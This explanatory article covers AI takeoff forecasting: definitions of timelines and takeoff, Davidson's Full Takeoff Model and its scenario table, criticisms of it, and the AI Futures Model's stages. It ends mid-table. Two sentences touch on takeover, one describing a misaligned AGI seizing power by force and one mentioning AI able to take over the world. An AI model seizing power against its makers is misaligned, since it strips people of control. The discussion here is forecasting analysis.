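# AI takeoff scenarios under short, medium and long timelines

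## What are timelines, takeoff and a scenario grid?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from partly useful to transforming the world. Forecasters disagree about when it will begin and how long it will last, with estimates of its length ranging from days to decades. The two questions seem connected, so forecasters often make separate takeoff forecasts for early and late arrivals of advanced AI, and sometimes a third for a date in between.

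A scenario grid presents such forecasts in a table. Each row is an arrival date, and each column is a low, central or high setting of some other quantity, such as the growth of spending on computer chips. Each cell gives a result, such as the length of the takeoff, the rate of economic growth or the level of risk. Reading a grid takes care, because "arrival" can mean very different events and there is more than one way to set an arrival date.

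### Timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a named milestone, and the choice of milestone can move the date by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes a simulation that forecasts timelines and takeoff together, includes both figures. Machines that beat people at every task could presumably also do every job, so some of the 69-year difference must come from the wording of the questions.

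The most common milestone is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly AI that can do almost any mental work a person can do. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can plan for from a distance but whose edge they cannot agree on up close. Ord's median forecast is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They are forecasting different events, so their disagreement may be smaller or larger than the eight years between their medians.

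### Takeoff

Takeoff is the time between two milestones, and a fast takeoff is a short one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to AI Impacts, a research group, he called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

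Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, chose earlier milestones. His main measure, in the 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, is the number of years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task here is any part of a job that the human brain does or that someone could do remotely. For a plumber, that includes diagnosing a faulty pipe and deciding how to fix it. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from adapting their workflows and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that AI can perform the task and that there is enough computing power to run all the copies needed to replace the people who now do it.

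Davidson defines AGI as AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks, so his takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. One forecaster could therefore predict a takeoff of three years and another a takeoff of three days without disagreeing, because they are measuring different periods. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson calls his starting point of 20% fairly arbitrary. He explains that a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

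The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of an AI project, to superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Takeoff by this measure can start while most of the economy still runs on human labour, because the first milestone concerns only programming inside one AI company.

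Setting an easier first milestone makes the takeoff longer, even if nobody's view of the future changes. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, points out on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a mild version of it in mind. They start measuring earlier, so they see a longer period between "AGI" and radical superintelligence than someone with a stricter definition would.

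In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed that avoids the word AGI. He defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff would thus give the world several years of extraordinary growth before growth becomes explosive. Davidson's report generalises this to the ratio between successive doubling times. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. By his figures, the five doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2.

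"Slow" in this sense can still feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple case in which AI and human output add together and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins at about the time AI output equals human output. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of that level, a little over 1% of human output. If human output also grows by, say, 3% a year, total output more than doubles over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. But nearly two-thirds of the increase comes in the last year.

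### Capability and impact

Davidson's automation measure tracks what AI could do, and Christiano's test tracks what has happened to the economy. Davidson calls the first capability takeoff and the second impact takeoff, and he describes how either could be faster than the other. Impact takeoff would be slow despite a fast capability takeoff if AI abilities rose sharply within a year but regulation and safety concerns kept advanced systems out of most workplaces, and those barriers took several decades to come down. Impact would rise more steeply than capability if better AI were also easier to adopt, because the delay between invention and use would keep shrinking. In Davidson's extreme version, regulation blocks nearly all economic use of AI until a misaligned AGI, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, suddenly takes power by force.

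Davidson thinks impact is probably the more important question, but he trusts his capability forecasts more, because forecasting impact requires all the same assumptions plus several about factories, laws and fitting AI into existing businesses. Economic output is also a poor measure of very capable AI. Going from 100 billion to 1 trillion AGIs might raise GDP by much less than a factor of two, because building a house still takes machines and materials. But nobody can straightforwardly observe a capability measure such as "the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate", and Davidson admits that such quantities may exist only inside his growth model.

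### Effective compute and the gap to cross

To date these milestones, Davidson places them on a scale of computation, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Developers run an enormous number of these operations to train an AI system, and better algorithms get more out of each one. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. In an example from Davidson's summary, one FLOP run with 2025 software may achieve as much as ten run with 2020 software.

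The training requirement for an AI of a given level is the effective compute needed to train it, counted in FLOP at base-year algorithms. Davidson's median for AGI is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If AI able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks needs 10^32, then AGI needs 10,000 times as much. That ratio is the effective FLOP gap, here four orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). The length of the takeoff is then approximately a distance divided by a speed:

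takeoff time ≈ effective FLOP gap ÷ average growth of effective compute

In one example in the full report, AGI requires a million times as much effective compute as some weaker AI. Spending on training grows by 30% a year, while operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow by 40%. These are continuous growth rates, so they add up to 110%, and effective compute triples each year. At that pace, a millionfold increase takes about 13 years. Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, replaces the constant growth rates with ones that rise as AI takes over research work.

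This framework assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the methods of 2020, and that later ideas only reduce that amount. Scott Alexander, who explained the framework on his blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, instead expect a new kind of AI that works much better than present methods and makes the calculation irrelevant.

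### Three ways to fix an arrival date

In a grid that gives takeoff lengths for early and late arrivals, each length is conditional on the arrival date. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. For example, Ord reads Kokotajlo's forecast as a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term and a 35% chance that it arrives during the next. If the current term ends without it, the chance for the next term becomes 35% divided by the remaining 72%, or about 49%. Likewise, the probability that takeoff lasts under a year given AGI before 2030 can be very different from the overall probability that it lasts under a year.

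Forecasters who use a model can condition on a timeline by changing an input until the milestone arrives early or late, then see what takeoff the model predicts. Alexander found that in the online version of the Full Takeoff Model, AGI arrives earlier with a lower training requirement and later with a higher one.

They can also condition by filtering, which means running many simulations with randomly drawn inputs and keeping only those in which the milestone arrives in a chosen period. For example, the AI Futures Project kept the runs in which a superhuman coder, a milestone from its earlier forecasts, arrived in 2027.

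Setting and filtering can give different results even in a toy model with two inputs. In this model, which uses invented numbers, AGI requires either 6 or 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's largest training run, and effective compute grows by either 0.5 or 1 order of magnitude a year. Takeoff is the last four orders of magnitude before AGI.

| Distance to AGI | Growth of 0.5 a year | Growth of 1 a year |
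|---|---|---|
| 6 orders of magnitude | AGI in 12 years, takeoff of 8 years | AGI in 6 years, takeoff of 4 years |
| 12 orders of magnitude | AGI in 24 years, takeoff of 8 years | AGI in 12 years, takeoff of 4 years |

If AGI arrives in 12 years, the predicted length of takeoff depends on how the forecaster reaches that date. In the slow, distant case, AGI arrives in 24 years. A forecaster who brings that date forward to 12 years by halving the distance to AGI predicts a takeoff of 8 years, while one who does so by doubling the growth rate predicts 4. A third forecaster treats the grid's four cells as equally likely simulations and keeps the two in which AGI arrives in 12 years, which have an average takeoff of 6 years.

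With growth held at 0.5 and only the distance changed, the takeoff lasts 8 years whether AGI arrives in 12 years or 24. Filtering by arrival date instead gives an average takeoff of 4 years for arrival in 6 years, 6 years for arrival in 12, and 8 years for arrival in 24. This is because AGI can arrive within 6 years in the toy model only if growth is fast, and fast growth also shortens the takeoff. Filtering therefore shows what else to expect on learning that AGI came early, but not what would happen if someone moved the date by changing one factor.

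The remaining method, which needs no model, is to ask people a conditional question. Cotra asks readers to suppose that at some point in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields will make in each calendar year. People in her "fast takeoff" camp expect a burst of software progress to produce a vastly superhuman AI, and then expect technologies that would have taken humans centuries to develop to arrive within months or even days. Those in the "slow" camp still expect the world to become unrecognisable within years. She suspects that many sceptics expect research to go only modestly faster, or just to keep up its previous pace.

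Such a question specifies the date but not the reason for it. One respondent may shift today's expectations to 2028, which resembles setting. Another may ask what the world must have been like for AI to get there so soon and revise other beliefs to match, which resembles filtering. Cotra says that holding the date fixed is artificial, since people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect to wait longer for automated science.

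### Short, medium and long

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines, which label the grid's rows, have changed over time. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" saw a real chance of extremely advanced AI in perhaps 10 or 20 years, while people with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would come within about 30. She mentions a 2016 post that spent 8,500 words arguing that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%. By 2025, in her account, estimates from industry leaders and traditional sceptics ranged from 3 to 20 years.

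Ord counts Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, among the most prominent supporters of very short timelines. In January 2025 Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. As an example of a long timeline, Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median forecast for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Before ChatGPT, a forecast 20 years out would have been considered short. Ord mentions "medium" timelines only in passing and gives no date for them.

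The shift has not reached everyone. In a forum comment on Toner's essay, a reader wrote that a room of computational physicists had recently laughed at the idea of AI taking their jobs soon, and that one had answered "not in our lifetimes".

Rows marked "short" in different grids can be compared only if each gives the calendar years, the milestone and the date of the forecast. For example, in 2016 a forecast of AGI in 2035 fell within the window that Toner calls short. A decade later, Ord used 2035 to illustrate how different the world could look if timelines turned out to be longer, with 2028 as his early case.

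## How did the Full Takeoff Model cross timelines with other assumptions?

The scenario grid with short, medium and long timelines originated in Davidson's 2023 report. He could estimate how long a takeoff would last if people did all the work of improving AI, but he knew of no simple formula for a takeoff in which AI does a growing share of that work. He therefore ran a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, under several timelines and with faster and slower settings of its other inputs. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) summarises how the model works.

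Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a website where readers can enter their own inputs and use a "timelines analysis" to compare several scenarios side by side.

The model builds on Bio Anchors, in which Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with biological brains and trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation it would take to train advanced AI. Bio Anchors also estimates when developers could afford that much computation. Davidson added an easier milestone, AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, so that the same kind of calculation also gives the time between the two milestones.

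### The distance from 20% to 100% of tasks

Davidson's central estimate of the effective FLOP gap is four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence is weak, and different kinds of evidence point to different sizes.

The gap can't be larger than the distance from existing AI to AGI. When Davidson wrote, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and his median requirement for AGI was 10^36, so the gap had to be under 12 orders of magnitude. He also thought even 10^27 FLOP would not be enough for 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to nine.

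For a closer estimate, Davidson looked at how much AI had improved with more training. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. He guesses that two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 might cover the gap, which would take about 300 × 300 times as much compute, or roughly five orders of magnitude more.

Studies of brain size and intelligence suggest a smaller gap. Davidson uses them to estimate that a 10% larger brain adds about 5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 120 points, by what he calls a heroic extrapolation. That seems enough to go from doing useful work on some tasks to being competent at all of them. If a model ten times larger needs 100 times as much training compute, the gap is only two orders of magnitude.

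Some tasks may require training in which the AI has to work for a month, rather than ten seconds, before it gets useful feedback. A month is more than 100,000 times as long, so this would make the gap larger than five orders of magnitude. The gap could also be smaller, because it can be hard to automate part of a job without reorganising all of it. An AI that can take over 20% of tasks with little disruption may therefore already be close to taking over the rest.

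The simulation also derives the training requirement for every other percentage of tasks from the size of the gap between 20% and 100%. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* explains that each extra order of magnitude of compute unlocks more tasks than the one before, and that going from about 1% to 20% of tasks takes half as many orders of magnitude as going from 20% to 100%. With his central estimates, AI can perform about 1% of tasks after a training run of 10^30 FLOP, 20% after 10^32, half after slightly less than 10^34, and all after 10^36.

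Davidson's best guess was that going from AI that can perform 1% of tasks to 20% takes at least as much extra compute as going from 20% to 100%. He did not build this into the model because it would have ruled out too many scenarios. If AGI requires 10^30 FLOP and the gap between 20% and 100% is four orders of magnitude, his guess implies that AI could perform 1% of tasks after a training run of 10^22 FLOP. Developers had far exceeded that by 2022. But automating 1% of the world's work would be worth about $500 billion a year, and estimates of AI revenue at the time were between $10 billion and $100 billion.

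### How fast people would cross it

Davidson first estimates how fast people would increase the three components of effective compute without help from AI: spending on the largest training run, operations per dollar, and the efficiency of the algorithms.

Davidson expects investment to speed up sharply when companies and governments realise how much AI is worth. In the model, this "wake-up" happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. Before then, the inputs to hardware research grow by about 4% a year and the inputs to software research by about 20%. Afterwards, they grow by 17% and 25%. He based such figures partly on earlier surges in demand, such as wartime munitions production and American defence and space research after the Second World War.

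Spending on the largest run can rise in two ways. The world can buy more chips, and developers can use a larger share of the world's chips for a single run. Davidson estimated in 2023 that this share could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that by 2030 there would be room for only a 10- to 100-fold increase. These are his approximate continuous growth rates after wake-up:

| Component of effective compute | Growth per year after wake-up |
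|---|---|
| Share of the world's chips used in the largest run | 72%, until it reaches a cap |
| World spending on chips | 22% |
| Operations per dollar | about 23% at first, then rising |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 31% |

Together these come to nearly 150% a year, or about two-thirds of an order of magnitude. Davidson's rounded figures are 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share of chips is rising and 0.4 once it stops. If the increase in that share covers one of the four orders of magnitude, the other three take about eight years. A gap of two orders of magnitude would take two or three years, because the fast early phase would cover half of it. Takeoff length therefore depends heavily on the size of the gap, even before AI contributes anything.

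The growth rates for hardware and software depend on how much progress each unit of research produces. In Davidson's reading of the historical data, every time cumulative spending on hardware research doubled, operations per dollar doubled about five times. For software the figure was about 1.25. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model, meaning that progress depends on research effort and each improvement takes more effort than the last. To double the efficiency of algorithms, cumulative research has to increase by about 74% (a factor of 2^(1/1.25)). To double operations per dollar, it has to increase by only about 15%.

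Returns to research also fall over time in the model, reaching zero at the technology's physical limits. If hardware is six orders of magnitude from its limit and each doubling of research produces two doublings of performance, each doubling of research will produce only one after three orders of magnitude of progress. The model also includes a penalty for running research in parallel, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

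Hardware progress depends on the total research ever done, so a few years of higher spending affect it only slowly. Davidson calculates that if annual spending growth jumps from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to start growing by more than 10% a year.

### What AI adds to its own development

At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and looks up the percentage of tasks that AI can perform after such a run. It also checks whether the world has enough computing power to run the copies of the AI needed to replace people at those tasks. The newly automated work speeds up research and raises economic output, both of which increase the effective compute available at the next step.

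Automating half of all research tasks would more than double research output in the short run. People could move to the other half and get twice as much done on each task there, while AI at least kept up on its own half. AI could also do far more of its tasks than people ever did, which would help further, although the remaining human tasks would still hold up the rest. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, Davidson's estimate of the increase lies between these two values:

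smallest increase = 1/(1 − x)

largest increase = 1/(1 − x)^3

The exponent of 3 comes from Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining human tasks limit output. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by between 1.25 and 2, automating 50% by between 2 and 8, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64, so most of the acceleration comes late. According to the full report, AI starts to contribute significantly to hardware and software progress when it has automated about 25% of tasks, and to spending on training when it has automated about 45%.

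Equipment limits the gains even if AI automates all mental work. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no new equipment would raise economic output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the limiting equipment is the chips needed for experiments. The model also assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than other work, so when AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy, it may already do 40% of those in AI research.

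With every input at its central estimate, the model gives a takeoff of about five years. Without AI's contribution, it gives about twelve years. This is longer than the eight years from the simple calculation because the simulation includes bottlenecks and delays.

The returns to research also determine what happens after AI can do all of the research. If the number of chips stays fixed and AGIs work on improving the algorithms they run on, progress speeds up when each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles software efficiency, and slows down when it doesn't. Davidson calls the accelerating case a software-only singularity.

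Davidson's main evidence comes from image recognition. Between 2012 and 2017, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell 18-fold, while the number of computer vision researchers grew by about 19% a year. This implies about three doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research, well above the threshold of one. He then reduces the estimate to about one, mainly because research on this particular problem probably grew faster than the field and because returns should worsen before AGI arrives. He raises it again because AGIs could also discover new abilities, and lowers it because they would need chips for experiments. He puts the chance of a software-only singularity at 65% and expects that one would improve software by two or three orders of magnitude before slowing down. He writes that he doesn't "trust any of these lines of evidence" on how long it might last.

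### The scenario table

An appendix to the full report compares takeoff with and without AI's help in five scenarios. "Best guess" means Davidson's central value for each input. "Aggressive" values produce a faster takeoff and "conservative" values a slower one, regardless of when AGI arrives. A small effective FLOP gap, for instance, is aggressive even though it can delay AGI by leaving less time for weaker AI to help with research.

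The appendix takes its scenarios from the report's sensitivity analysis and labels the timelines only as short, medium and long. The medium best-guess result matches the central run, in which AGI requires 10^36 FLOP, the gap is four orders of magnitude, and AI can automate all cognitive tasks in 2044. Davidson also publishes an easier case, with a requirement of 10^33 FLOP and a gap of three orders of magnitude, which reaches full automation in 2038, and a harder case, with 10^39 FLOP and a gap of six orders of magnitude, which reaches it in 2050. He does not link these cases to the table's short and long timelines, so their dates may not apply to those rows.

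The figures are takeoff lengths in years, from 20% to 100% automation. "Research tasks" are those in hardware and software research.

| Scenario | Economic tasks, with AI's help | Economic tasks, without it | Research tasks, with AI's help | Research tasks, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Medium timeline, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
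| Long timeline, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 18.0 | 56.8 |
| Medium timeline, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Medium timeline, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 | 32.3 | 49.4 |

Going from the short to the long timeline makes the takeoff about four times as long for economic tasks, from 3.7 to 15.7 years. On the medium timeline, going from aggressive to conservative settings makes it about 67 times as long, from under five months to 27 years. For research tasks, these changes make it about 4 and 54 times as long, respectively.

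In this table, nearly all of the timeline's effect on takeoff length comes from the long timeline. Takeoffs on the short and medium timelines differ by only 1.3 years, so knowing which of those two is right would help far less in predicting the takeoff's length than knowing whether the aggressive or the conservative settings are right.

This comparison somewhat understates the effect of timelines, however, because the aggressive and conservative scenarios push many inputs to the ends of their ranges at once. When Davidson varied the inputs one at a time, takeoff length depended most on the training requirement for AGI, which is also the main influence on the timeline. The effective FLOP gap came second, followed by the penalty for parallel research and the returns to software research. The other inputs combined still matter more than the training requirement. The combined extremes are also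 unlikely, and only about 1% of Davidson's random simulations produced a takeoff longer than 28 years.

This table covers five of the nine combinations of three timelines and three settings. It lacks the aggressive and conservative results for both the short and the long timeline. If changing the timeline scaled takeoff length by the same factor in every setting, the short aggressive takeoff would last about 0.3 years, the short conservative one 20 years, and the long conservative one 85 years.

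But that assumption is doubtful, because conservative settings include a wide gap, which may not be compatible with a low training requirement. With both, AI that can do 20% of tasks would need so little compute that it should already exist. The short conservative cell may therefore describe a combination that the evidence rules out, or one that requires a smaller gap than the medium conservative cell. Settling what belongs in that cell requires running the model with stated inputs.

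### The effect of AI's help

Davidson concludes that AI's help makes the crossing about 2.5 times as fast overall. That is close to the average across the ten comparisons in the table, but the individual figures vary widely. For economic tasks, AI's help shortens the takeoff by a factor of 4.5 on the short timeline, 2.8 on the medium one and about 4 on the long one. Under the medium timeline's conservative settings the factor is only 1.7. (Davidson's summary gives about 12 years for the central run without AI's help, which is closer to the table's 12.5 for research tasks than to its 14.0 for economic tasks.)

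Without AI's help, automating the economy takes longer on the short timeline (16.5 years) than on the medium one (14.0 years). The likely reason is a shortage of chips, which the *Takeoff speeds report* notes can arise when AGI needs little compute to train. Developers may then build AGI before the world has enough computing power to run copies in place of every worker. The research figures fit this explanation, since replacing researchers, who are far fewer, takes only 8.8 years. With AI's help, chips and software improve soon enough that the short timeline again has the shorter takeoff.

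Even without AI improving itself, the subject of much of the debate about fast takeoffs, the medium takeoff lasts anywhere from 0.9 to 46.5 years, a factor of about 52. Most of the table's wide range between the aggressive and conservative scenarios must therefore come from other assumptions, such as the size of the gap and the growth of investment.

### Criticisms of the model

Because the gap matters so much, the evidence for it has attracted some of the strongest criticism. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer argues that some of Davidson's evidence measures something other than the gap. AI passed through the whole range of human ability at Go while it was still useless at many other jobs, so the compute needed to get from a weak Go player to a champion reveals little about the distance between the easiest and hardest kinds of work. The reviewer also objects to averaging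 estimates that are lower limits. If one line of evidence shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least five, then the gap is at least five.

The published report partly addresses this. Davidson describes comparisons within a single skill, and comparisons between brains, as low-end estimates. He also adopts the image the reviewer recommends, in which AI rises like a tide over the roboticist Hans Moravec's landscape of human abilities. But he still settles on four orders of magnitude, although two of his own lines of evidence suggest five or more. The reviewer's argument is stronger. At Davidson's later growth rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, each extra order of magnitude adds about two and a half years to a takeoff that AI does not speed up.

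Because the model derives the whole curve of requirements from the gap, raising the requirement for AGI can have the odd effect of lowering the requirement for the easiest tasks. Suppose a forecaster raises the AGI requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP but still thinks that 10^32 is enough for 20% of tasks. The gap grows from four to seven orders of magnitude. The distance from 1% to 20% is always half the gap, so the requirement for 1% of tasks falls by a factor of about 30, from 10^30 to about 10^28.5. Wake-up also comes sooner, which brings forward the surge in investment. Davidson accepts that a different curve would change the results somewhat, but he suspects that the size of the gap matters much more than the exact shape.

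Davidson also discusses several objections to dividing the economy into a fixed list of tasks. One is that new kinds of work will appear, and AI that could do every job from 2020 might not be able to do all of the new work. He replies that the model can treat new work as a growing need for the old tasks that AI can't yet do, though he admits that the objection has some force.

Another of these objections, which directly affects the grid, is that the model makes AI's ability to perform a task depend only on the largest training run so far. In practice, automating one task often makes neighbouring tasks easier to automate, because it standardises the work around them. Davidson thinks that accounting for this would make very fast takeoffs somewhat less likely, since AI would face many tasks before anyone had automated the ones around them. It would also make very slow takeoffs less likely, since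 years of partial automation would make the remaining tasks easier to automate. The aggressive and conservative results would then be closer together.

The reviewer also questions how the model combines hardware and software. In the model, a better algorithm multiplies the value of every operation by the same amount, however large the training run. The reviewer cites a 2021 study of neural networks for modelling speech, in which the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale. If that trend continued from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, switching to the transformer would be worth about 150 times more than the model allows. Three more changes like it would together be worth several million times more, which would bring AGI much closer.

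A chess experiment in Davidson's appendix, which compared Fritz from 1998 with Stockfish from 2021, partly supports this argument. Stockfish could match Fritz with about 100 times less computation when Fritz ran on a small amount, and with about 500 times less when Fritz ran on 100 times that amount. But Stockfish's lead in playing strength shrank over the same range, from about 1,000 Elo points to 800. Davidson therefore considers it ambiguous whether better software depends on larger hardware. The extrapolation from LSTMs is also a long one, covering twelve orders of magnitude.

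AI can also do better by thinking for longer, without any more training. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He estimates that by the time the world can train an AGI, it will have enough chips to run about 10 trillion of them, so there should be plenty of computing power for longer thinking. The default model leaves out this trade-off between thinking time and training. The reviewer thinks it should be included because the case for it is strong and the results are very sensitive to it. Davidson largely agrees that it is important. He estimates that it could reduce the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000 or more, and that including it brings his central date forward by about five years.

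All these changes would leave progress continuous, but the reviewer worries more that it won't be. A new way of prompting or designing language models might "push us rapidly over the finish line" within a few years. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, is an example of this kind of advance. Such an advance might give AI abilities that no reasonable amount of extra compute would have given the older method. The reviewer compares the whole project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft, but also calls the report close to the best that this kind of analysis can achieve.

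Davidson puts the chance of a large jump in AI progress around the human level at about 6%, with a large jump meaning more than ten years of earlier progress at once. He starts from a study by AI Impacts that found substantial jumps in 20 of 38 technological trends. He divides that rate by four because the researchers had gone looking for jumps, and by four again because AGI is so broad and recent AI progress has been so continuous. This gives about 3%, which he doubles in response to an argument about how quickly humans surpassed chimpanzees. Both divisions by four are guesses, and dividing by two each time would give about 13% instead of 3% before the doubling.

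Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a related argument, comparing self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. Nothing dramatic happens in a pile of uranium below a critical threshold, but just above it the reaction grows explosively. Davidson accepts that this shows how a very sudden takeoff could happen, but objects that it gives no estimate of how long AI would take to go from being slightly useful in software research to doing all of it. He thinks Yudkowsky's arguments are compatible with a takeoff lasting anywhere from one year to thirty.

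The model also leaves out the delay between developing an AI and putting it to use. Davidson allows for some of this delay in his definition of "readily", which requires that firms could adapt within a year. He expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production than in businesses that deal with the public. The reviewer replies that a delay is not equivalent to a smaller gap, because if every advance takes at least some fixed time to deploy, growth can't keep accelerating without limit, whatever the size of the gap. Outside the model, Davidson lengthens his takeoff estimates by about 30% in general to account for delays and other practical difficulties. He also adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because of possible jumps.

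Davidson acknowledges further gaps. The model has no separate input for training data, which could slow a takeoff if good data were hard to obtain. It also has no account of why companies invest, and he describes its assumptions about investment before and after wake-up as "hacky". Other critics think the dates are too early. A review by Kannegieter, posted on LessWrong with Davidson's encouragement, gives five independent arguments for later median timelines. A reader persuaded by these might move towards the table's long-timeline row, where the best-guess takeoff is about three times as long as in the medium row.

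No published test shows how well the model predicts real progress. The reviewer suggests starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with what happened over the following ten years, though Davidson probably chose some of the inputs to fit that period. Another suggestion is to look for surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027.

The reviewer also recommends measuring each input's importance differently. Davidson varies one input while holding the others at their central values, but an input that has little effect there could have a large effect when the others are far from those values. The reviewer suggests averaging each input's effect over many values of the other inputs, and calculating how strongly each input correlates with takeoff length across all the random simulations.

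## What happens when simulations are sorted by arrival date?

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project picked out the simulations in which AI became a superhuman coder in 2027. These were about twice as likely as simulations in general to have the conditions for a very fast takeoff. Part of this link follows from how research works in the model, and part comes from a correlation the modellers put in by hand.

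### From coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model simulates software research at a leading AI company. Like Davidson's model, it tracks effective compute and lets AI speed up research, but it starts from how well AI does on programming tasks rather than comparisons with the brain. The model has three stages that use the same formulas.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The project estimates when this will happen using the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of programming task, in time a skilled person would need, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The model extrapolates the growth of this horizon until it reaches a level that the forecaster considers long enough to replace a company's coders. To replace them, an AI with 5% of the company's computing power and no human coders would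 have to keep research going as fast as today's human coders could without any AI.

The simplest extrapolation assumes the horizon doubles at regular intervals. In the model, doubling slows if growth in chips or staff slows, and speeds up as AI accelerates research. The model also makes each doubling easier than the last. The project chose this because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which regular doubling never reaches. If Kokotajlo switches to regular doubling and keeps his other inputs, the Automated Coder arrives five years later, in 2034.

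In the second stage, AI catches up with people in research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, an AI with the taste of the company's best human researcher. At that point the company no longer needs human researchers. The stage is short if AI already has good taste when it takes over coding, if its taste improves quickly, or if faster coding speeds up research a lot.

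Faster coding helps only up to a point, because the company still needs chips to run its experiments. The modellers are very unsure where that point is. Their 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour, with no additional chips, is 2 times to about 200 times. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment without needing more chips, so it drives most of the later progress.

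The third stage covers what happens once AI does all the research. It includes a "superintelligent AI researcher", whose lead over the best human researcher, measured in standard deviations, is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. The model places a researcher at the 99.9th percentile 3.1 standard deviations above the median and assumes that their experiments are worth 3.7 times as much as the median researcher's. An AI with a lead of 6.2 standard deviations over that researcher would be 9.3 above the median. If every further 3.1 standard deviations multiplies the value by 3.7 again, the AI's experiments would be worth 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 50, times as much as the median researcher's.

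No human researcher has been that far above the median, so nobody can check the figure of 50. A survey of 12 people gives the project some evidence that value multiplies this way within the human range. The model also slows the growth of taste as taste approaches an assumed limit.

Takeoff in this model ends with superintelligence, and the project describes its conversion from research skill to general ability as very rough. In some simulations, the step from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes only months. In others, progress stalls and resumes only as the company gets more chips.

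### When each doubling is faster than the last

Whether progress accelerates or fizzles depends largely on a quantity the project calls *b*. The research speed-up is how many times faster AI makes software research, and *b* is the time it takes to double divided by the time the previous doubling took. For example, if the speed-up takes 12 months to go from 10 to 20 and then 6 months to go from 20 to 40, *b* is 0.5.

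Each doubling takes less time than the last if *b* is below 1, and more time if *b* is above 1. This table shows how small differences in *b* add up over many doublings if the first doubling takes one year and *b* stays constant.

| *b* | Time for the second doubling | Time for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
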